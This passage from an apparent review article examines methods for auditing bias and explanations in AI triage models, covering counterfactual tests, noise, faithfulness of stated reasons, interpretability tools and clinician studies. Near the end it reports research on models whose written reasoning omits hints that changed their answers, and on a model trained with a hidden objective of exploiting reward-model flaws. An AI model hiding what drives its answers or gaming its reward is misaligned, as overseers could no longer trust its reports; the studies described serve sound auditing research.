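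The result for race conflicts with some earlier work. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency cases and found that recommendations varied with race, housing and income without a medical reason. The studies differed in their models and questions, and an effect that is inconsistent across models may still be real in one of them.

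Aljohani and colleagues audited ten open models using the records of 352 children. They added one sentence at a time and compared each model's triage levels with and without it. The prompt told the models to ignore race, language, housing and similar details. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B before and after the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further) on triage cases.

| Sentence added | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
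|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.0% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| New confusion | 0.3% | 77.8% | 0% | 89.5% |

Adding even the unremarkable sentence about stable housing led the original model to rate 18.2% of the children as less urgent. Comparing a note with and without an extra sentence therefore mixes the effect of adding any sentence with the effect of its content. Comparing the two housing sentences with each other is more informative. It shows that the original model raised the urgency rating far more often for homeless children than for children with stable homes.

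The last row checks that the model still responds to medical facts. Without it, a model whose triage levels never changed would look perfectly fair. The row also gives the closest equivalent to a weight for new confusion in a language model, though it isn't a true weight because the percentage depends on the starting levels. For example, a child already at level 2 should stay there when confusion is added.

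Across all the added details, the fine-tuned model changed 5.3% of its answers and the original model changed 16.0%. GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, changed 40.8%, and the medical model MedGemma-27B-IT changed 41.2%, so neither size nor medical training guaranteed stability. Aljohani and colleagues got similar results for their own model on 245 cases in the style of the ESI handbook, but they had also trained it on 245 handbook-style cases, so the two sets may overlap.

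### Telling bias from noise

Language models can give different answers to the same text. The software often picks words partly at random, and even with the randomness set to zero, small differences in how a server runs the calculation can change the result. If a model assigns a patient to level 2 nine times out of ten and to level 3 otherwise, two runs on the same note will give different levels 18% of the time. An evaluator who had changed "man" to "woman" between the runs could mistake that difference for bias.

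Before their audit, Aljohani and colleagues ran every case five times to check whether each model's answers stayed the same. Seven of the ten models gave identical answers each time. One small medical model gave the same triage level in all five runs for only 3.7% of the children, so the researchers left it out.

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested five models on 9,346 pairs of cases from a Boston emergency department. The two cases in each pair differed only in the patient's gender and first name. The records had no names, so the researchers invented them. Every model changed the triage level in at least 9.9% of pairs. Young and Matthews had decided in advance to attribute any rate below 5% to chance, and they concluded that all five models were systematically sensitive to gender.

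They measured random variation directly in only one model, Gemini-3-Flash, by running 500 cases twice. Two of the 499 usable pairs differed. Another experiment gives a rough estimate for all five models. In it, they removed the name, age and gender from both versions of every case, which should leave two identical texts.

| Model | Level changed when gender and name differed | Level changed when both were removed, with age | Changes that made the woman less urgent, per change that made the man less urgent |
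|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Young and Matthews treat removing these details as a remedy for bias that worked for some models and failed for others. A simpler reading is that the middle column measures noise, so most of the changes in DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron could have occurred without any change of gender. This estimate of noise is imperfect because a model may be less stable when the patient's age is missing.

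The direction of the changes is better evidence of bias than their number, since noise should lower the urgency rating of women and men equally often. DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in about 766 pairs and the man less urgent in about 356. The difference of 410 pairs, or 4.4% of the total, is a fairer measure of its bias than the 12% of pairs in which its answer changed. For chest pain, where doctors have a history of underestimating women's risk, it rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10. Nemotron changed its answers more than three times as often as DeepSeek, but its net difference was only 1.8%, with men rated less urgent more often.

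Comparing average outcomes would probably have missed DeepSeek's bias. Within each triage level it assigned, hospital admission rates for women and men differed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A shift affecting about 4% of patients has little effect on such averages.

Young and Matthews cite *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) as evidence that details that act as proxies for a patient's identity can cause bias even when explicit identifiers are hidden. A gender-swap test cannot detect this bias, because both versions of a case list the same medicines and complaint. Evaluators would have to change those details too, or compare the model's errors for real women and men.

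### When the answer format affects the result

Some people now ask a chatbot whether to go to hospital. In February 2026, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, in *Nature Medicine*. Across 960 interactions based on 60 patient scenarios, the tool undertriaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Mount Sinai raises concerns over ChatGPT triage safety*.

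The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows that this figure comes from answers about only two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The figure represents 33 of 64 answers, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. The tool recommended emergency care all 128 times for stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta.

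Critics have argued that the answer format can produce apparent failures. The prompt required one letter: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency room now. There was no letter for "today", and the tool had to choose even if it would normally have asked a question first. In one answer about ketoacidosis, the tool chose C but named the condition and advised emergency care if vomiting persisted. A patient who read the full answer might go to hospital sooner than one who saw only the letter.

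The answer format does not account for every error. Several of the asthma answers said that the attack was not immediately life-threatening, although the test results pointed to impending respiratory failure. To find out how much the format matters, evaluators could run the same cases with free-text answers and ask doctors to judge what a patient would do after reading each answer.

The researchers also varied details that should not affect urgency. They found no significant effect of race or gender, but the study was too small to rule one out. The tool undertriaged 17.0% of the clearly urgent cases when the patient was Black and 14.3% when the patient was White. Within the margin of error, the effect on the odds ranged from about halving them to multiplying them by 7.5.

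Two effects could be found without access to the model's weights. In borderline cases, the share of answers that shifted rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when someone, such as a friend or relative, played down the symptoms. Test results also affected whether the model showed a banner that directs people in crisis to help. For a patient who described suicidal thoughts and a method, the banner appeared in all 16 conversations without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them.

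### Recovering a hidden threshold

A triage recommendation depends on how likely an emergency is and on how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. In a regression, designers express the second factor as a threshold. A language model has no written threshold, but *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to infer one. Researchers ask the model for the probability that a patient needs emergency care, ask separately for a recommendation, and look for the probability above which it recommends emergency care.

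Sending a patient with probability p to hospital is worthwhile if:

p × cost of a missed emergency > (1 − p) × cost of an unnecessary referral

At the threshold t the two sides are equal, so a missed emergency counts as (1 − t)/t unnecessary referrals. A model that refers patients above a 20% threshold behaves as if missing an emergency were 4 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. At a threshold of 5%, the ratio is 19. Doctors can debate these ratios as they debated the penalty of 30 in the Pittsburgh pneumonia project. They can also state their preferred ratio in the prompt, as the researchers did in some conditions, and check whether the threshold changes.

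The inferred ratio is correct only if the model's probabilities are accurate. If only 5% of the patients given a 20% probability of an emergency actually have one, then a 20% threshold implies that a missed emergency is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, not 4. The hospital therefore has to check the model's calibration on its own patients before inferring the ratio.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

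Unlike a neural network trained on vital signs, a language model can write a reason for every recommendation. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026) consider this an advantage for triage in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*. They also found that language models handled missing data and changes in the patient population better than conventional machine learning did.

A stated reason is faithful if it describes what led to the answer. It can sound sensible without being faithful. Suppose a model assigns a patient to level 3 and gives stable vital signs as the reason, but would have assigned level 2 if a remark about 17 visits in the past year had been deleted. The remark influenced the decision, and the stated reason omits it.

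Researchers test faithfulness by planting an influence and checking whether the explanation mentions it. Neither of the two examples here concerns triage. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Miles Turpin and colleagues, 2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for a new question, and wrote arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) added hints to questions for models that write out long reasoning before they answer. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

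Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) that the hint test counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Any short account of a calculation with billions of weights must leave something out. They found that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Allowing models to write more raised the share of explanations that mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. Even a hint that the model never mentioned could influence its answer through the reasoning it wrote.

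This is a good reason not to dismiss written reasoning altogether. A nurse who says "level 2 because of low oxygen" has not lied by leaving out the pulse. But for a hospital evaluator, whether an explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete matters less than which influence it omits. If a frequent-visitor label moves patients down the queue and the explanations never mention it, staff cannot correct the problem by reading them. Such explanations might also fall short of what the EU Court of Justice required in the credit case.

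Stated reasons are more useful as suggestions of what to test. Several of ChatGPT Health's asthma answers noted that the patient could speak in full sentences and was not using extra muscles to breathe. A doctor can see at once that these answers give too little importance to the blood and lung tests. An evaluator can delete the remark about full sentences from the case and run it again. If the answer stays the same, the remark was probably not decisive.

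A model's instructions are no more reliable a guide to its behavior than its explanations. Young and Matthews told the models to base decisions only on clinical severity and not to let demographics influence them. DeepSeek still rated women less urgent 2.12 times as often as men, compared with 2.15 times without the instruction. In Gemini, the ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10.

Asking for reasoning can also make the answers worse. Young and Matthews instructed five models to work through the complaint, vital signs and expected resources before choosing a triage level. They measured agreement with nurses' levels using weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and gives more weight to large differences than to small ones. Agreement fell in all five models, least in Mistral (from 0.50 to 0.37) and most in Gemini (from 0.60 to 0.01).

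With this prompt, Gemini assigned 93% of patients to level 1, whereas nurses had assigned only about 17%. Young and Matthews suggest that the models treated every risk they listed as another reason for urgency. A result this extreme could also have a technical cause, such as software that read a number in the reasoning as the final answer. The researchers tested only one such prompt, on models not specifically built to reason. Nurses also often assign the wrong level, but no plausible error rate would justify putting nearly everyone at level 1.

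### Measuring inside the model

As a language model reads a note, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. Unlike the weights, activations change with each patient, so researchers can compare them between patients.

A probe tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. To build a probe for gender, researchers run 1,000 notes through the model, half about women and half about men, and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a small logistic regression that predicts gender from those numbers. If the probe predicts gender accurately in notes it was not fitted on, the information is present at that layer. This doesn't mean that the model uses it for triage, just as a nurse can know that a patient is a woman and still assign the level fairly.

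Activation patching tests whether information inside the model affects its answer. In an invented example, the model gives a woman with chest pain a 60% probability of triage level 3 and an otherwise identical man 40%. Researchers save the model's activations from the woman's note, then run the model on the man's note and, at layer 12, replace the activations for the words about gender with the saved ones. The model then finishes the calculation. If the man's probability of level 3 rises to 56%, the replacement has reproduced 16 of the 20 percentage points, or 80% of the difference. Repeating this for every layer and word shows where in the model gender influences the result.

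Hiba Ahsan and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*. They found that information about a patient's gender was concentrated in the middle layers. By patching it, they could change the gender of patients in case descriptions the model wrote, and alter its predictions of conditions associated with gender, such as depression. Race was spread more widely through the model and harder to change. An evaluator would therefore find it easier to locate and test the influence of gender than of race.

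Probes and patching require researchers to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts they did not think of. One activation usually plays a part in many unrelated concepts, so reading activations individually is not informative. The autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a much longer list, which researchers call features. Training minimises:

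reconstruction error + penalty × total strength of the active features

The first term keeps the rewritten version close to the original, and the second keeps most features at zero. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is most active and name it, for example "shortness of breath". Finally, they increase the feature or set it to zero and see how the model's answer changes.

Ahsan and Byron Wallace applied autoencoders to Google's Gemma-2 models in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?* (2025). They found a feature that was active for phrases such as "African American" and for words such as "incarceration". Strengthening the feature increased the predicted risk that a patient would become belligerent. A counterfactual test would have revealed the link with incarceration only if someone had thought to try that word.

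Suppressing the feature reduced bias in simple tasks but helped little in realistic clinical ones. A hospital could therefore use an autoencoder to find a problematic association and still have no effective way to remove it. Durán and Jongsma's objection to explaining one program with another also applies to this method. Changing a feature and observing the result partly answers the objection, but the feature's name remains a human interpretation.

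Some questions about how a model uses information can be answered without looking inside it. In a real triage conversation, facts arrive one at a time. A patient might begin with back pain and mention tightness in the chest two minutes later. Most evaluations give the model everything at once, so they cannot show whether it gives too much importance to what came first. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) tested conversations in which facts arrive gradually and found that the patient's opening statement had too much influence. It altered the conversations to separate the effect of the statement's content from the effect of its position.

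A hospital could run a similar test by moving the sentence about back pain to the end, then restoring the order and changing only the complaint. Emergency doctors also anchor on early information, so a fair test would compare the model with doctors who hear the same facts in the same order. If the model did worse, researchers with access to the weights could use patching to find the layers where the opening statement overrides the later facts.

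### What a hospital can do with each method

| Method | Access needed | Use for an evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual tests | permission to run the model thousands of times | finding which details change a patient's level, how often and in which direction | misses details that nobody tries |
| Stated reasons | the model's written output | finding misread facts and choosing what to test | may omit what decided the answer |
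| Probes, patching and autoencoders | the weights, and software that records and changes activations | locating an influence and finding unexpected associations | needs specialists, and has little evidence from triage |

A hospital that uses a commercial model over the internet can normally use only the methods in the first two rows. The developer, or outside researchers to whom it gives access, would have to take any measurements inside the model. A hospital that runs an open model such as Qwen2.5-7B on its own computers can use all the methods.

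A counterfactual test needs enough cases to distinguish a small bias from chance. Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 pairs of notes that differ only in gender, and 120 pairs receive different levels at random. Chance will often produce a split such as 65 pairs favoring one gender and 55 the other, and the split will exceed 71 to 49 about one time in 20. The hospital could therefore miss a net bias of 1%, or ten patients in every thousand. It can reduce the noise by running each note several times and using the most common level, if it will also do this with real patients.

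A hospital's test results apply only to the combination of model, prompt and answer format that it tested. Young and Matthews's reasoning prompt changed Gemini's agreement with nurses far more than switching to any of the other four models would have. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests when it edits the prompt, even if the vendor has not changed the model's weights.

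## Do explanations help clinicians notice a model's errors?

A good explanation leads clinicians to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but some explanations may do only one of these. Suppose software recommends the right triage level for 90 of 100 patients. A nurse who always follows it is right 90 times. If explanations help her correct 5 of the 10 errors but lead her to reject 10 correct recommendations, she is right only 85 times. An experiment therefore has to include both correct and wrong advice and measure how often clinicians follow each.

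### A random explanation

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) gave 32 physicians in Vienna four hours to decide, from patient records, which of 59 critically ill patients should get an intensive care bed. For each patient, the physician estimated the chance of survival, saw a computer's estimate, made a second estimate, and chose between intensive care and palliative care. The physicians believed that two AI systems were advising them and that only one explained its reasoning, but both gave the same estimate. The explanation was a chart of real and fictional factors whose importance the researchers had generated at random.

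The researchers measured how far each physician moved towards the advice:

weight on advice = (first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − advice)

Weight on advice measures how far a physician's estimate moves toward the advice, as a fraction of the initial gap between them. A physician who goes from 40% to 47% after seeing advice of 60% has a weight on advice of 7/20, or 0.35. The median was 0.35 without an explanation and 0.31 with one, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.115). Physicians did not change their estimates in 30% of cases, and in the rest they typically moved halfway to the advice.

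The typical change in estimated survival was only 4 percentage points, but it could affect who got an intensive care bed. Based on the study's odds ratio, a 4-point increase raises a borderline patient's chance of admission from 50% to about 64%.

The explanation was meaningless, and some physicians questioned factors in the chart in a questionnaire afterwards. Their doubts may have made them more sceptical of the advice. The study was designed to detect a difference of 0.2 in weight on advice, so it could have missed a smaller one. It measured how far physicians followed advice, not whether they caught mistakes, and none of them saw a genuine explanation.

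The clearest effect was on trust. Months later, the researchers asked the physicians how much they had trusted each system. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 7 out of 10 to the system that explained its advice and 4 to the other. A random chart had apparently increased trust without changing how much physicians relied on the advice, so a hospital can't judge an explanation by asking staff whether they trust the software.

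Comparing genuine explanations with scrambled ones would be a more direct test. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* made this comparison for software that recommends insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the contributions of the inputs without telling the clinicians, but in only 10 cases, too few to detect a modest effect.

### Deliberately biased models

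In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help when the model is wrong. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They diagnosed two patients without help, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

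The explanations were heat maps, which colour the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted features outside the lungs that reveal age, such as low bone density.

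| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no model, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 73.0% | |
| Accurate model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

In the study, clinicians lost 11.3 points by using a biased model. Heat maps recovered only about 2.3 of those points, which could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so heat maps may still help, but a hospital shouldn't count on them to protect patients from a biased model.

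To catch the error, a clinician had to notice that the coloured areas were outside the lungs and then decide that this was a reason to reject the diagnosis. Sarah Jabbour, who led the study, said that clinicians must understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. Each clinician also saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice that the model gave the same answer for every very old patient. A line of text saying "age over 80: pneumonia much more likely" might have been easier to reject.

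### When people can see the weights

A regression's weights show its rule directly, without a heat map to interpret. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on whether seeing the weights helps people catch mistakes. The 3,800 participants were members of the public, who estimated apartment prices with help from a regression that used either two or eight inputs. Some saw its weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, while others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices.

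People who saw the weights of the two-input regression were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions for ordinary apartments no more closely than people who saw a black box with eight inputs. Following the regression more closely would have helped, because it was more accurate than the people were on these apartments.

The researchers included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms to test whether people caught mistakes. The regression added $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms, so it predicted a price that was far too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not.

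Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that people who were busy with the numbers overlooked the apartment itself, and the third and fourth experiments fit this explanation. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the regression, and those who then saw the weights did no worse than the others. In the fourth, people who saw the weights were again less likely to correct the price, but this difference essentially disappeared when a message pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The results for the eight-input regression also fit, since people who saw all of its weights did worst at estimating ordinary prices.

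These participants had no training in property valuation, whereas a nurse knows a good deal about breathing and confusion. Even so, the third and fourth experiments suggest two inexpensive changes to triage software. The software could have the nurse choose a level before it shows her the recommendation, and it could warn her when a patient has an unusual combination of findings. The physicians in Laxar's study made their own estimates first and still moved about a third of the way towards the advice, so the first change would not stop staff from following bad recommendations.

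### Agreement is not the same as catching errors

Much of the other research measures which explanations clinicians like, or how often they agree with the software. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, reviewed ten real cases in which a model had predicted whether a patient arriving at the emergency department with COVID-19 would need a hospital bed. They compared explanations from SHAP, a Bayesian network (a diagram of how factors affect each other's probability) and a tool called AraucanaXAI, and preferred SHAP because it was simple.

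The clinicians agreed with the model 86% of the time on average, which, according to the study, may be a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it properly. But agreement would also be high if the model was usually right. To tell the two apart, researchers have to look separately at the cases the model got wrong.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* measured how long clinicians took to decide. When they agreed with the software, they took a median of 48 seconds with a score alone and 38 with a score and explanation. When they disagreed, they took 61 seconds without an explanation and 84 with one, though the second difference was not statistically significant. The study interprets this as clinicians relying too heavily on the explanations.

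That is plausible, but a clinician may also decide faster because the explanation confirms what she has already found. Practice could also have made decisions faster, because the cases with explanations were the last five of the ten. Laxar's physicians spent 198 seconds on their first patient and 152 on their last, and their reliance on the advice did not change.

A plausible explanation can also change a clinician's mind when the advice is wrong. One senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that a plausible explanation would make them rethink their view. This is useful if the doctor has missed something, but if the software is wrong, such an explanation could be worse than none.

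Some studies with encouraging results gave clinicians only correct advice, so they can't show whether explanations help clinicians notice errors. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, explanations improved clinicians' accuracy, but so would anything that made clinicians more likely to follow the advice.

Information that makes clinicians more sceptical can lead them to reject correct answers. *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* reports a randomised trial in which pharmacists checked mock prescriptions. Pharmacists whose software expressed uncertainty about its answer were more likely to reject a correctly filled prescription, even when the software advised them to accept it, than those who used a black-box version or worked alone. But pharmacists with the black-box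 version relied on it too much when it was wrong.

Whether clinicians notice an error also depends on how obvious it is. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, 38 intensive care physicians received treatment recommendations in a realistic simulation, and most of them promptly rejected the unsafe ones. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, the cases were deliberately difficult, and physicians adopted wrong suggestions in 29 of 51 consultations. That study did not vary the explanations. Triage errors are often more like those in the second study, because assigning level 3 to a patient who needs level 2 rarely looks absurd.

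### Written reasoning

The best recent result in favour of explanations comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* randomly assigned 101 radiologists to groups, and together they made 2,020 assessments of cases with text and images. One group worked alone. The others saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the diagnosis.

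Radiologists could compare each step of the reasoning with the patient's symptoms and scan, which may explain why the reasoning helped more than a heat map. The ranked list did not have the same benefit, so extra information alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The study was presented as a proof of concept, and specialists with time to study an image work under very different conditions from a nurse with a queue of patients.

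Heat maps have a weaker record. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, rated only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The 0.8-point gain from the heat map was not statistically significant, and it is similar to the 1.5 points that heat maps added when clinicians used the accurate model in Jabbour's experiment. In both studies, most of the benefit came from the prediction.

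### A triage tool in working emergency departments

The best test of explained advice in everyday triage is Andrew Taylor and colleagues' evaluation of the TriageGO software at three American emergency departments, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* analyses the finances of the same departments and describes what the nurses saw. The software displayed a recommended triage level within seconds, along with reasons it produced by turning the patient's SHAP values into ordinary sentences.

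The three departments introduced the software at different times between May 2021 and April 2023, and the researchers compared the 180 days before each introduction with the 180 days after.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at level 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| Patients at levels 4 and 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |
| Median stay | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |
| Visits | 81,464 | 89,259 |

The first two rows imply that the share at levels 1 and 2 fell from about 27% to 25%. After adjusting for other differences between the two periods, the researchers attributed 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the software. The stay covers the whole visit, including treatment, so the wait to see a doctor did not necessarily fall by 15.6 minutes.

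None of these figures measures the accuracy of triage. To measure that, evaluators would have to compare the levels with what later happened to the patients.

The study also can't show whether the explanations helped, because nurses received the recommendation and the reasons together. Patients' stays might have shortened just as much if nurses had seen only the recommendation. The departments could have separated the two effects by showing the reasons only on randomly chosen shifts. It is also uncertain how much the software as a whole contributed, because the three departments may have changed in other ways during the pandemic. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* warns that unmeasured factors could account for part of the improvement.

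### Seconds at the bedside, weeks at a desk

Laxar and colleagues called their task rapid triage, but the physicians had about four minutes for each patient and typically used three. Emergency call handlers must decide faster. *To explain or not to explain?* considers handlers whose software monitors calls for signs of cardiac arrest and detects it better than they do. A handler who disagrees with an unexplained alert has no time to investigate, so she can only follow it or ignore it. The paper argues that such a system doesn't really support a decision, and that patients might even do better if the system made the decision alone.

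An explanation could give the handler something to check, but only if she can take it in while a caller is waiting. It would also have to reveal a mistake that is visible in a single case, and many errors in weights are not. In the invented triage model, patient B's risk of deteriorating is 7.6% if new confusion has a weight of 1.0, and 13% if the weight is 1.6. If the true risk is 13%, a nurse who sees 50 patients like B in a year should expect 6 or 7 to deteriorate, while the model with the lower weight predicts about 4. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and no explanation of a single prediction would reveal it.

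An evaluator with the records of 2,000 such patients would find that about 260 deteriorated, whereas the model predicted 152. Chance would almost never produce a gap that large. She could find the error without any explanation, then use the weights to work out where it came from.

An evaluator could catch Jabbour's biased model even more easily by comparing its predictions with the correct diagnoses. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients over 80 have pneumonia, and the model predicts it for nearly all 1,000. The evaluator would see about 700 false alarms in one age group, without having to interpret a heat map. The clinicians in the experiment saw three biased predictions and did not have the correct diagnoses.

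Besides having time and outcome data, an evaluator can choose which patients to put into the model. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their experiment, they read the weights, saw that the model overvalued extra bathrooms, and invented an apartment that it would misprice. Seeing the weights made participants less likely to correct a bad price, but the researchers had used the same weights to find one. The doctors who objected to the asthma rule were also reviewing a model rather than treating a patient.

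The nurse has the advantage of seeing the patient. If a record lists oxygen saturation as 85% but the patient is chatting comfortably, she can check the sensor, while an evaluator may never learn that the reading was wrong. Finding wrong entries in a record may be the most practical use of an explanation at the bedside, but the experiments by Laxar, Jabbour and Poursabzi-Sangdeh did not test whether explanations help people do this. Their disappointing results are therefore weak evidence about that use, though they support the warning by Ghassemi and colleagues against relying on current explanation techniques for decisions about individual patients.

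### Experiments with people who look for faults

Several experiments have tested people whose task was to examine the model. Ribeiro and colleagues, who developed LIME, trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suggested it might be using snow. After they saw LIME's explanations, only 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

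The students did much better than Jabbour's clinicians, although both groups saw which parts of an image a faulty model relied on. The students were judging a classifier, while the clinicians were diagnosing a patient. The students also saw ten predictions together. Anyone can recognise that snow is irrelevant, but it is harder to recognise that a model is using bone density to estimate age.

Data scientists have done less well with tabular data, which is closer to triage records. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed another 197 as they used SHAP and additive models to look for common faults in a dataset and model. Many trusted the charts too readily and few could accurately describe what the charts showed, so training in statistics does not guarantee that an evaluator will use these tools well.

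Explanation tools can also miss a model's errors. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Julius Adebayo and colleagues trained image models to rely on planted signals and tested whether explanations revealed them. The explanations were ineffective when the user did not know what to look for, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a slightly blurred background. Some explanations also pointed to signals that the model did not use. An evaluator who already suspects that a model relies on age can test that directly, so she most needs explanations to reveal the faults she hasn't thought of.

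Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic came closest to a formal evaluation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to exploit known flaws in the systems that score such models' answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective within three days. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. The successful teams combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and carefully chosen questions, so the experiment is better evidence for broad access than for any one kind of explanation.

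Only one team was in the restricted group, so the result could partly reflect differences in skill. All four teams also knew that a fault had been planted, whereas a hospital's evaluators don't know whether there is anything to find. Neither this experiment nor the three before it tested a triage model or gave the testers records of what later happened to patients, which a hospital evaluator would normally examine first.
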